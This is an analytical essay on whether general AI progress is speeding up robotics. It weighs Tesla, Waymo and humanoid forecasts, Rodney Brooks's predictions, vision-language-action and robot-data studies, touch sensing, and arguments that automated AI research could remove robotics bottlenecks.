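On a call in January 2025, Musk promised that Tesla would launch unsupervised driving in Austin, Texas, by June 2025 and expand to other American cities soon afterwards, Fortune (2025) reported. He also promised on the call that the system would work in California and many other regions of the country by the end of the year, according to Autocar.

The Austin service did open that year, but with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat to intervene if necessary. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) put the original fleet at 30 cars and counted at least seven accidents by October, even with those employees on board. Musk said in October that the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, but in November he spoke of doubling it, which would make 60. He also wanted to be in six more cities by the end of the year, including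 Phoenix, Miami and Dallas, but Tesla reached none of them. According to investingLive's *Tesla shares drop 5.6% after earnings*, he expected in October 2025 to remove the safety staff from large parts of Austin by the end of the year, but in December paying passengers still had a Tesla employee in the car.

Tesla's cars did need less human supervision in 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that unsupervised rides began in Dallas in April. Public rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no controls for a human driver, began in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. By the end of September, Tesla had counted nearly 2 million unsupervised miles, eight times its total three months earlier. Waymo was giving 450,000 rides a week in late 2025. If those rides averaged four miles, its cars covered about 1.8 million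 miles a week, almost as many as Tesla's total.

Tesla's figure also depends on what "unsupervised" means. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that Tesla's supposedly driverless taxis all had a human on board or in a car following them. Teslarati, which usually reports favourably on Tesla, describes the Dallas cars as unsupervised but does not mention cars following them.

Private Tesla owners are still waiting for unsupervised Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla now aims to offer it to them in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its Robotaxi zones and only if they add their cars to its taxi fleet (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, these zones cover parts of six metropolitan areas, where the taxis mostly keep to slow roads. The article adds that cars with an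 older Tesla computer cannot drive unsupervised at all, although their owners had paid for the software.

Regulation explains some of the delay. California requires a safety driver in every Tesla taxi in the San Francisco Bay Area. Federal regulators are also examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab as meeting safety standards, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026). But Waymo carried passengers without a driver in both San Francisco and Austin in 2025, so neither city's rules prevented a driverless service. Poor reliability is the more likely cause, at least in Austin.

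This failure counts against a simple version of the bottleneck view. Tesla had millions of cars collecting data, and Waymo had about 2,500. If the quantity of driving data had been the main bottleneck, Tesla should have been first. Waymo used more kinds of sensor, detailed maps and a slower expansion from city to city, any of which may have mattered more than the quantity of data. The failure provides little evidence about the general-factor view, because Tesla relied on software and data made for driving.

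### Did anyone forecast from general AI progress?

The clearest example is from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the processors that most AI companies use and computers and software for robots. In January 2025 he said that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was just around the corner, implying that the methods behind language models would soon do for robots what they had done for text.

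Huang's forecast cannot count for either view, because he gave no date or test and it can reasonably be read as right or wrong. A robot that millions of people could use for whatever they liked had not arrived by late 2026. But if he meant models that can learn many different chores from one round of broad training, Physical Intelligence's robots arguably met the description within a year.

Makers of humanoid robots have made more specific forecasts. Brooks cites the chief executive of one such company, who predicted that 10% of American households would have robots by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots. Tesla hopes its Fremont line will eventually make a million a year, so three years of full output would supply less than a quarter of that number. Tesla's much larger factory in Texas is still under construction. The deadline has not passed, but limited production capacity alone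 makes the forecast very unlikely to come true.

Even a successful launch might not show much about AI. According to Brooks, the companies' plans at the start of 2026 for putting robots in customers' homes all involved a person operating the robot remotely. A company could therefore deliver its robots on time without having solved the problem that has kept them out of homes.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by November 2026 | Main causes of failure |
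|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2022: Optimus could be in production | End of 2023 | Missed by almost three years | Hardware, production |
| Musk, 2024: at least 1,000 Optimus robots working in Tesla's factories | 2025 | Missed; none doing useful work in January 2026 | Hardware, production, probably transfer |
| Musk, 2025: Optimus on sale to other companies | Second half of 2026 | Tesla now says late 2027 | Hardware, durability, transfer |
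| Musk, 2025: unsupervised driving in Austin | June 2025 | Missed; the service opened with safety staff on board | Reliability |
| Musk, 2025: unsupervised driving in California and many other regions | End of 2025 | Missed | Reliability, regulation |
| Waymo: taxi services in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Kept | None |
| Huang, 2025: a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics | None | Too vague to score | None |
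| Head of a humanoid company: robots in 10% of American homes | 2030 | Open | None yet |

The forecasts in this table are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to work out a success rate. Musk made five of the eight, and the three about Optimus are nearly the same forecast with different dates. His forecasts are easy to check because he speaks to investors every quarter and journalists keep the transcripts. Fortune (2026) notes that he has been making promises about self-driving for more than a decade, so writers now look for the next one to fail.

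Companies also make modest forecasts, which attract less attention. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion for expansion, so it had as much reason to exaggerate as anyone, but it named the cities it would enter in 2025 and then entered them. In October 2026 Tesla's head of AI software said that Dallas would get the Cybercab next, and it did within a month. Some makers of humanoid robots have also played down their products. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, a handheld computer that Apple launched before the technology was good enough.

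### How did the best-known sceptic do?

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and has worked on humanoid robots since 1992. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about cars, robots and space travel, each with a date, and he has scored them every January since. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled robots to warehouses and competes for attention and investment with makers of the humanoids he criticises.

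Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reviewed the whole list in mid-2026 and marked several items correct before their dates had arrived. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Prediction of January 2018 | Brooks's date | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | He counts language models, from 2023 |
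| A talking assistant that keeps long-term context | In use by 2025 | Too optimistic, he says |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any American home, including steps | Not before 2026 | None shown by the middle of the year |
| A driverless taxi service in 50 of the 100 largest American cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in 5 in 2025 and aimed for 10 in 2026 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind |
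| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere within part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo came close by January 2025 |

Brooks's record looks good, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right because they fail only if the event happens early. Someone who wrote "not before 2100" beside every item would have a perfect score today. Brooks marks a forecast correct even when the event still seems far off. He concedes that he was too optimistic overall. For most items, he did not say when he thought the event would probably happen, so readers cannot measure how good his dates were.

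Crediting him with predicting language models is also generous, because he had predicted something beyond deep learning and, as he explains in the same scorecard, language models are built from deep neural networks. But he was right that something new would dominate the field from about 2023 and that researchers had already published its central idea.

Waymo's taxis are the hardest case to judge. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that the company's San Francisco service looked and felt like what he had predicted, but had arrived eight years early. He put the prediction under "hemming and hawing", his heading for things that appear to have happened but not in the way everyone had been promised, instead of marking it wrong. His reason is that remote staff still help the cars.

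Brooks believes that driverless cars need remote human help every few miles, though the companies do not publish the figure. A power cut that put out traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is evidence that they rely on such help. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sometimes sent a request for a human to confirm that it was safe. They sent so many requests at once that replies were late, and waiting cars blocked the streets.

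Under the rule used here for Musk and Chollet, a forecaster cannot tighten the conditions afterwards. In 2018 Brooks did write "driverless", which people then generally took to mean no human help at all. He also wrote that the car would pick up and drop off anywhere, and he finds that Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely stops at his door. The prediction therefore holds as literally worded. But a reader who planned around it in 2018 would have expected no taxi with an empty driver's seat until the 2030s, and would have been badly misled. For the 50 cities, Brooks relaxed the wording to his own disadvantage and agreed to count services with remote staff.

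His forecast about Tesla was clearly wrong. In January 2026 he wrote that a Tesla taxi with no steering wheel was years away from any realistic deployment and might never happen. The public could ride in one by September. The service was small and covered parts of two cities, so he could argue that it was not a realistic deployment, but he had not set a minimum size.

Brooks was also too sweeping about humanoids. The first of his dozen reasons to disbelieve the companies was that their robots had not demonstrated any practical work. Figure's pilot at a BMW plant was practical work, although it was narrow and took place in an orderly factory.

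His main forecast for the next ten years is that robots' dexterity in everyday use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036, though he allows that it may improve markedly before then. He bases the forecast mainly on the sense of touch, and he expects better general models to make little difference. The forecast doesn't include a list of tasks or a success rate, so supporters and critics could look at the same robot in 2036 and disagree about who was right.

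### Machines that beat expectations

In April 2025 Beijing held its first half-marathon for humanoid robots. Only 6 of the 21 entrants finished, and many fell over, had their heads come off or spun out of control, according to Smithsonian Magazine (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. A year later more than 100 robots took part. Lightning, made by the smartphone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, beating the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds, according to Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026).

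Someone extrapolating from the 2025 result would hardly have predicted this, but general AI probably contributed little to it. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reports that a second Lightning robot, under remote control, finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. Autonomous navigation therefore added only about two minutes, so most of the gain over 2025 must have come from a body that could run fast without falling or overheating, and from the software that controls its stride. Trend Hunter's *Honor's Marathon Robot Wins Beijing Half-Marathon* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, mentions 95-centimetre legs and a powerful liquid-cooling system that Honor designed in-house.

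Running also suits robots because they repeat one movement thousands of times on a hard road and don't need to use their hands. A robot could halve its time again without getting any better at loading a dishwasher. Brooks similarly notes that makers of dancing and somersaulting robots train them for the exact floor on which they will perform.

Holson's Robot Olympics were a fairer test of general ability because the chores differed so much. Physical Intelligence's success there partly fits both views. The company started with one broadly trained model, which is consistent with the general-factor view, though the training included robot recordings. It then adapted the model separately to each chore, as one would expect under the bottleneck view. Most chores needed only a few hours of new recordings, which suggests that much of the necessary skill came from the broad training. The gripper was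 physically unable to do two of the chores, so no improvement in the model would have helped with them.

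## Does a better general model make a better robot?

Physical Intelligence's success at household chores does not show whether general training or robot recordings mattered more. Researchers can test this by changing one and holding the other fixed. If the general-factor view is right about robots, a better general model should make the same robot more successful, even with the same recordings.

### From a picture to a movement

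Many robot foundation models start from a vision-language model, a general model trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. Developers turn it into a vision-language-action model, which outputs movements instead of words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, use a very simple version of this design:

1. The vision encoder, the part of the model that handles images, turns the current camera picture into lists of numbers.
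2. The model turns the instruction, such as "pick up cube", into similar lists.
3. The main network processes both together with one extra item, the "action query". Training shapes this item so that it gathers whatever bears on the next movement.
4. A small added network converts the result into the next few movements of the gripper, including whether to open or close it.
5. The robot carries out some or all of these movements, and the process starts again with a new picture.

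The added parts contain less than 1% of the model's parameters. Training uses recorded demonstrations. For each recorded moment, the model predicts the movement, and training reduces this error:

training error = (predicted position − recorded position)² + gripper error

The gripper error is large when the model confidently predicts an open gripper and the demonstration shows a closed one. (In practice, the researchers use a variant of squared error that gives less weight to very large misses.) General knowledge comes only from the starting point, a vision-language model that can already tell a carrot from a spoon. Robot training then adjusts all of that model's parameters.

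### Changing the general model

Zhang and colleagues applied this procedure to nine open vision-language models, using the same robot data, and tested them in three simulators. In Calvin, the robot attempts five tasks in a row in a scene whose colours differ from those in training. In SimplerEnv, models trained on recordings of a real robot attempt four short tasks, such as stacking a cube. Libero has ten longer tasks on a fixed table.

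| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | Calvin, tasks completed out of 5 | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.4 | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8.3 | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B without general pretraining | 8.3 | 1.77 | 18.2% | Not tested |

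The last two rows are the best evidence here for the value of general models. Without general pretraining, the robot's scores fell by more than half, as did the scores of the two other models the researchers retrained from scratch.

The choice of pretrained model mattered much less. Robot scores correlated with scores on general tests at 0.84 in Calvin, −0.36 in SimplerEnv and −0.19 in Libero, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that general ability predicts robot performance poorly. With only nine models, though, the true correlations in SimplerEnv and Libero could be as high as 0.4 or 0.5. Each SimplerEnv score also comes from only 96 trials, so chance could explain most of the differences between models there.

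The high figure for Calvin is doubtful too. It largely reflects a gap between six Qwen models and three others, whose general ability the researchers had to approximate from different tests. The four Qwen3-VL models provide a cleaner comparison because they belong to one family. Their robot scores did not rise steadily with size in any of the three simulators, and the smallest model did best in two. The largest uses only about a tenth of its parameters at a time, so its advantage over the others is smaller than its size suggests.

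These results count against a simple general-factor view, but only for small models in simulation. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that scores on another simulated benchmark, PolaRiS, are a good guide to real-world scores. A general model far stronger than any of these nine might still make a better robot.

### What the general models lacked

Zhang and colleagues also tried teaching the models about robots before the robot training. Training on 667,000 questions about recordings of real robots raised a model's score on such questions by 60%, but its average in Calvin fell from 3.86 tasks to 3.76. All seven kinds of extra training they tried, including pointing at objects and judging distances, made the robot perform slightly worse.

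The main weakness was in the vision encoder. When the researchers froze it during robot training, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's average score on Calvin fell from 4.06 to 2.82. Freezing the word embeddings made little difference. The researchers infer that language is not the bottleneck, but this conclusion is slightly too strong because they still trained the rest of the language network.

In another experiment, the researchers first trained Qwen3-VL 4B to predict a real robot's movements from real camera images. They then froze the encoder and gave the model the usual robot training. The robot succeeded in 45.7% of SimplerEnv trials if the encoder had been free to change in the first stage, and in 28.0% if it had not. The first stage probably taught the encoder visual details it had lacked, which matter for moving a gripper but not for answering questions about a picture. The encoder was not merely adjusting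 to simulated graphics, since the first-stage images were real. Robot data therefore reduced a domain bottleneck inside a general model.

### What more robot data adds

The Toyota Research Institute varied the robot data instead. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) compares models pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, covering more than 500 tasks, with models trained only on the task being tested. Both kinds process images and instructions with CLIP, an older general model that matches pictures to text, and generate movements by diffusion. Diffusion starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step to leave a usable sequence of movements. The robot, a pair of arms at a table, carries out 0.8 seconds of movement before the model computes the next sequence.

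The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. In the real trials, the order was random and the evaluators did not know which model was controlling the robot. These precautions are rare in robot studies.

Pretraining helped most when conditions changed. The team trained the pretrained model further on each of several simulated tasks that its pretraining data had covered, and compared it with the single-task model. The pretrained model did significantly better on 3 of 16 tasks under familiar conditions, and on 10 of 16 after the team changed conditions such as lighting, textures and camera positions. Robot data from many tasks therefore improved transfer, which Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle for robots in homes.

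Pretraining also cut the data needed to reach a given performance on new tasks, by a factor of three to five overall. For setting a breakfast table with a real robot, a pretrained model needed only 15% of the demonstrations to beat a single-task model trained on all of them. But the models still needed demonstrations of each new task, and success rates on complex tasks were often low.

The team also measured how performance grew with the amount of pretraining data. It pretrained models on a quarter of its own tasks, then half, then all of them, and finally added about 1,150 hours of recordings from other sources. When the models had few demonstrations of the new task, performance rose at every step, including the last, even though many of the added recordings came from other kinds of robot. The team suggests that less pretraining may be enough when there are many demonstrations of the task.

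The paper calls this a scaling law, but four amounts of data are a weak basis for extrapolation. The largest, 1,700 hours, is only about ten weeks of continuous recording.

### Planning without motor control

General models can also help a robot by planning its actions, even if they don't control its joints. In systems from companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind, a language model (the planner) decides what to do next, and a vision-language-action model (the executor) produces the movements.

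*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested planning alone by using a wheeled robot with no arms. The language model chose actions such as driving to a point on a map, taking a photograph or sending a message, and the robot's own software steered. The tasks were parts of delivering butter to someone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, completed 40% of its trials, while people using the same tools completed 95%. No model passed the test of noticing that the recipient had moved and asking where they were. Planning was therefore a weakness in 2025 that better hands would not have fixed.

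Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned for robots, succeeded in 27% of its trials. Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that such tuning does not improve planning. But each model had only 30 trials, so the difference is 12 successes versus 8, which could easily be chance. The tuned model may also have started from a smaller version of Gemini.

Planning and programming have since improved with newer general models. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees with no expertise in robotics programmed a robot dog to fetch beach balls, and the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase, in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked with almost no human help. It took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on four tasks that all the teams completed, according to AI Beat (2026). The fastest human team had taken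 181 minutes with the help of an earlier Claude, and the team without AI had taken 361 minutes.

The model probably saved most of the time in programming, since it could not have made the robot dog walk 19 times faster. Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. According to Anthropic's explanation, reported by Benzinga, the model could get the dog into position but could not control the dog's push on the ball precisely enough. Anthropic ran both tests on its own model, but the failure it admitted fits a division between planning and fine control.

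### Robots controlled by code

A general model can also control a robot arm by writing programs, which requires no demonstrations. Engineers provide functions that, for instance, take a picture, convert a point in the picture to a position in space, or move the gripper within safe limits. The model writes a program that calls these functions, then checks the result and revises the program.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness on 25 tasks, with success rates ranging from 2.7% to 73.3%. All had the same basic robot functions and no training on the tasks, so differences in task-specific robot data cannot explain the range, though the harness may account for some of it. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports success rates of at least 80% in seven of eight task set-ups on real robots, using the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code. A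 weaker model also succeeded more often when given written notes from earlier attempts.

However, part of the models' success comes from functions that engineers wrote. *CaP-X* (2026) compared 12 models and found that they succeeded less often as researchers removed ready-made functions. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) reports that high-level functions helped small models most. That project used a 27-billion-parameter model, running on a single workstation, to adapt a written procedure from one object to others without further training.

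The 73.3% score therefore does not measure the model's own dexterity. GPT-6 Astra struggled with soft materials and precise contact, which require more than the instruction "move the gripper to this point".

### The 100,000-year data gap

If fine control depends on robot data, the supply of that data limits how fast it can improve. The roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, calculates the shortage as follows:

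- A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model.
- The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings, which many robots had collected together in less than a year.
- At roughly one year of data per year, robots would match the general models' data in about 100,000 years.

The first figure is plausible. A person reading nonstop at 250 words (about 330 tokens) a minute would get through about 17 trillion tokens in 100,000 years.

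The last step assumes that data collection never speeds up. If the total doubled every year, it would grow 100,000-fold in about 17 years. If it grew tenfold every year, that would take five years. The announcement of a later talk, *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), gives the gap as a ratio of 100,000 to one. The ratio is the sounder version because it does not depend on a rate of collection.

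No one knows whether robots need as much data as language models. General pretraining more than doubled the scores in Zhang and colleagues' tests without any extra robot data, and Physical Intelligence needed only a few hours of new recordings for most chores. Goldberg expects large models to produce general-purpose robots eventually and disputes only how soon. The Robot Report contrasts his caution with the optimism of Musk and Huang.

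### Simulation, video and working robots

Simulation can generate robot data cheaply, and Goldberg agrees that it works well for flying, walking and even backflips. He considers it unreliable for handling objects, because the outcome depends on friction and tiny changes of shape that are hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

YouTube has 35,000 years of video of people, but this would fill only about a third of the gap even if every minute were useful. The video also lacks the motor commands a robot needs. Software would have to recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from two-dimensional images, which Goldberg does not expect in the foreseeable future.

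Figure and Tesla are betting that he is wrong. Figure argues that a humanoid sees and moves much like a person, so it can learn directly from everyday video. Tesla has had workers wear five cameras while they fold shirts or pick things up. These are plans by companies that want to sell humanoids. An independent test would have to show that adding the video makes a robot succeed more often at tasks for which it has few robot recordings.

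Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. A company would start with one job, use conventional engineering to make the robot reliable, and extend the robot's work to similar jobs as the data accumulated. His example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Its machines sorted more than 100 million packages in four years and together recorded 22 years of data, which helped the company move on to stacking packages.

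Ambi's dataset is 22 times as large as the one in Goldberg's comparison, yet it has not produced a general-purpose robot. The data mostly shows the same job, which takes about seven seconds per package. Larger fleets could have the same problem. If the 10,000 robots that Tesla plans for its Optimus Academy each recorded 20 hours a day, they would collect 100,000 years of data in 12 years, but its value would depend on how varied their practice was.

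Agents that write code partly avoid the shortage because they don't need a large set of demonstrations before they start. They combine a general model with established methods of geometry and control, much as Goldberg recommends.

### Does dexterity need touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks objects to the kind of data that companies collect as well as the amount. He argues that learning from huge datasets succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record them in a useful form. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. People have not developed a way to record touch, send it elsewhere and play it back, so a robot trained on videos of hands never receives the touch information that guides those hands.

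He supports this with research on human touch. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

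But she does light the match, so fingertip touch made the task much easier but was not essential. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned to handle small objects with a full sense of touch. A robot trained only on video would have neither advantage, so her success does not show that a robot could manage without touch.

Physical Intelligence's results weaken the argument as it applies to simpler chores. Brooks had cited the Robot Olympics, a list of chores devised by his colleague Holson, to illustrate how much humanoids still had to learn. Robots without touch sensors soon completed most of the chores, though not reliably. Brooks had also written that anyone could easily list another fifteen or thirty such tasks, so success on one list cannot settle the question.

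Some researchers do collect touch data. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person's gloved hand drives a robot hand fitted with touch sensors. It records the sensor readings together with the finger movements.

Brooks's claim could be tested directly by training the same robot on the same demonstrations with and without touch readings. If he is right, the readings should help a lot with striking a match and very little with folding a towel. Holson points out that folding a towel requires only a hand that can open and close, accurate to within one to three centimetres.

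### Which skills improve with which input?

General models most clearly improve a robot's ability to interpret a request, choose the next step and write control code. Training on robot data helps most clearly with controlling an arm from camera images, especially in changed surroundings. Visual recognition needs both, since general pretraining provides a much better starting point but the vision encoder still has to learn from robot recordings. For delicate contact, robots may need touch data, better hands or both, and no experiment described here separates the two effects.

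Planning and motor control cannot fully replace each other within a task. Suppose a robot chooses the right steps 40% of the time and, when it does, carries them out successfully 50% of the time. It then completes 20% of its tasks. Perfect planning would raise this to 50%, but going higher would require better motor control. As general models get stronger, the robot's success rate could therefore rise quickly and then plateau, and a forecaster who saw only the early gains would miss the bottleneck.

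The level of that plateau depends on the job. The functions engineers have already written may be good enough for a strong general model to succeed most of the time at moving rigid objects around a table. The plateau is probably much lower for plugging in a flexible cable or turning a sock inside out.

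## Could automated research remove the bottlenecks?

A general model that cannot control a gripper might still be able to do the robotics research needed to solve that problem. On this version of the general-factor view, motor skill will lag until AI can do that research, so the slow progress of robots is only weak evidence against it.

### An argument with four premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that automated research could remove the robotics bottleneck. He had once had some sympathy for the idea that robotics would hold back AI's effects on the physical world, but he came to believe that robots mainly lack good learning algorithms and that their hardware is nearly good enough. He thought cleverer methods, such as adding simulation to a model already trained on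 images and text, could make up for the shortage of robot data. If people had not found those methods by the time AI could do AI research, he thought hundreds of millions of automated researchers very likely would.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, has described how superintelligent systems might then invest heavily in robotics. They would convert car factories to make robots, much as governments converted factories in wartime, and create a robot economy within months.

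The argument needs four premises:

1. AI can automate research, including research on robots.
2. Better algorithms are the main thing robots lack.
3. Researchers can test new algorithms in simulation, or fast enough on real robots.
4. Companies can build good enough robots in large numbers.

If the four premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true would be only 41%. But they are probably not independent, since an AI that could automate research would also help improve simulators and factories.

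In the slower of Aschenbrenner's two timelines, AI makes AI research 1.5 to 2 times as fast in 2026 or 2027 and automates more than 90% of the work in 2027 or 2028. Superintelligence follows in 2028 or 2029. He allows "a few years of delay" for robots, partly because physical tests are slow and production takes time to grow. His critics therefore disagree with him mostly about how long these steps take.

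### How much research does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from engineers writing all their own code, before 2023, to agents writing entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its programming tool. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026).

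These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much research the AI does. Project Fetch, the robot-dog experiment, shows that the amount of code can be misleading. The human team with Claude wrote 10,309 lines, and the team without it wrote 1,136. Ilie and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, later wrote 1,045 lines and did at least as well as either team.

A comparison of research decisions is more relevant, though Anthropic was again assessing its own model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

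METR's independent test produced weaker results. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had produced a 33-fold speedup. METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500. Six AI models each started from a highly optimised version with a budget of up to $10,000, which would pay for a speedup of about 4% if people did the work. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

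*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the harvest but picks only the low-hanging apples. The human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so a researcher has to learn from failures. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little sign of this ability in models that repeatedly played a complex board game. Both tests date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better.

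### Is AI progress feeding itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, both roughly triple each year, which makes the return 1. One unit of algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed to reach the same training result by a factor of about 2.7 and adds about 6.5 ECI points. Each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

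Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain, spread over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, is only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. Under one estimate the paper lists, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would make the return 2.1 and put the threshold at about 7%, below 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore also be growing faster than the paper assumed, which would raise the threshold. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration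 "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, the product in the formula is about 0.56. If it stayed at that value, algorithmic progress would eventually run at more than twice the pace it would have without the feedback.

For lagging domains, the paper's distinction between narrow and broad capabilities matters more than the threshold. Only the skills that improve algorithms feed back into AI research, so AI research could accelerate while robots barely improve. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. They add that a narrow system might discover how to make models learn from very few examples and update during use. This would supply the mechanism that long-term memory still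 lacks, and it could help robots that have few recordings to learn from.

### Are algorithms what robots lack?

Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* objects that no algorithm can learn from physical data that nobody has collected, and that collecting it takes robots. Better methods can partly make up for missing data, as pretraining did in the Toyota Research Institute's experiments. But if the data gap is 100,000-fold, researchers would have to cut the data needed fivefold about seven times to close it.

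Even AI's history may not support the second premise. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress in AI has really been progress in data, such as better filtering and better practice environments. If he is right, automated researchers would have to produce good data for robots as well as write better training code.

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that hardware would limit robots even if their algorithms were perfect. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, whereas the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 and the Shadow dexterous hand 4. Neither robot hand could lift a ten-litre bucket of water, whatever software controlled it. However, Robonaut 2 went into space in 2011, so newer hands may be stronger.

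One reader replied under the essay that people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and that such robots could clean a messy house years ago. This suggests that if a person can do a chore by remote control, the robot's body is good enough and the bottleneck is control. By this standard, the second premise is plausible for tidying a room, but not for jobs that human operators can't do remotely either.

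### Can the experiments run inside a computer?

Researchers can test a new language model entirely on computers, but as Inference Magazine points out, they need slow and expensive physical trials to tell whether a robot has improved. Simulation avoids most of that delay and expense, and language models have had some of their clearest successes in simulation.

An early example was Eureka, a 2023 system described in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026). It used GPT-4 to write reward functions, the code that scores a simulated robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Eureka trained robots with these functions and used the results to improve the next versions. Its reward functions were as good as those of human experts in 83% of 29 test environments, including one in which a robot hand spins a pen. A follow-up, DrEureka, automated the random variation of simulations, which helps skills carry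 over to real robots.

A general model could therefore do one part of a robotics engineer's job, writing reward functions, at expert level in 2023. Household robots were still unreliable three years later, so writing reward functions was evidently not the main obstacle. Eureka also needed many full training runs. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, the model instead observes a single trial and rewrites the control program. This takes much less computation but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from long training.

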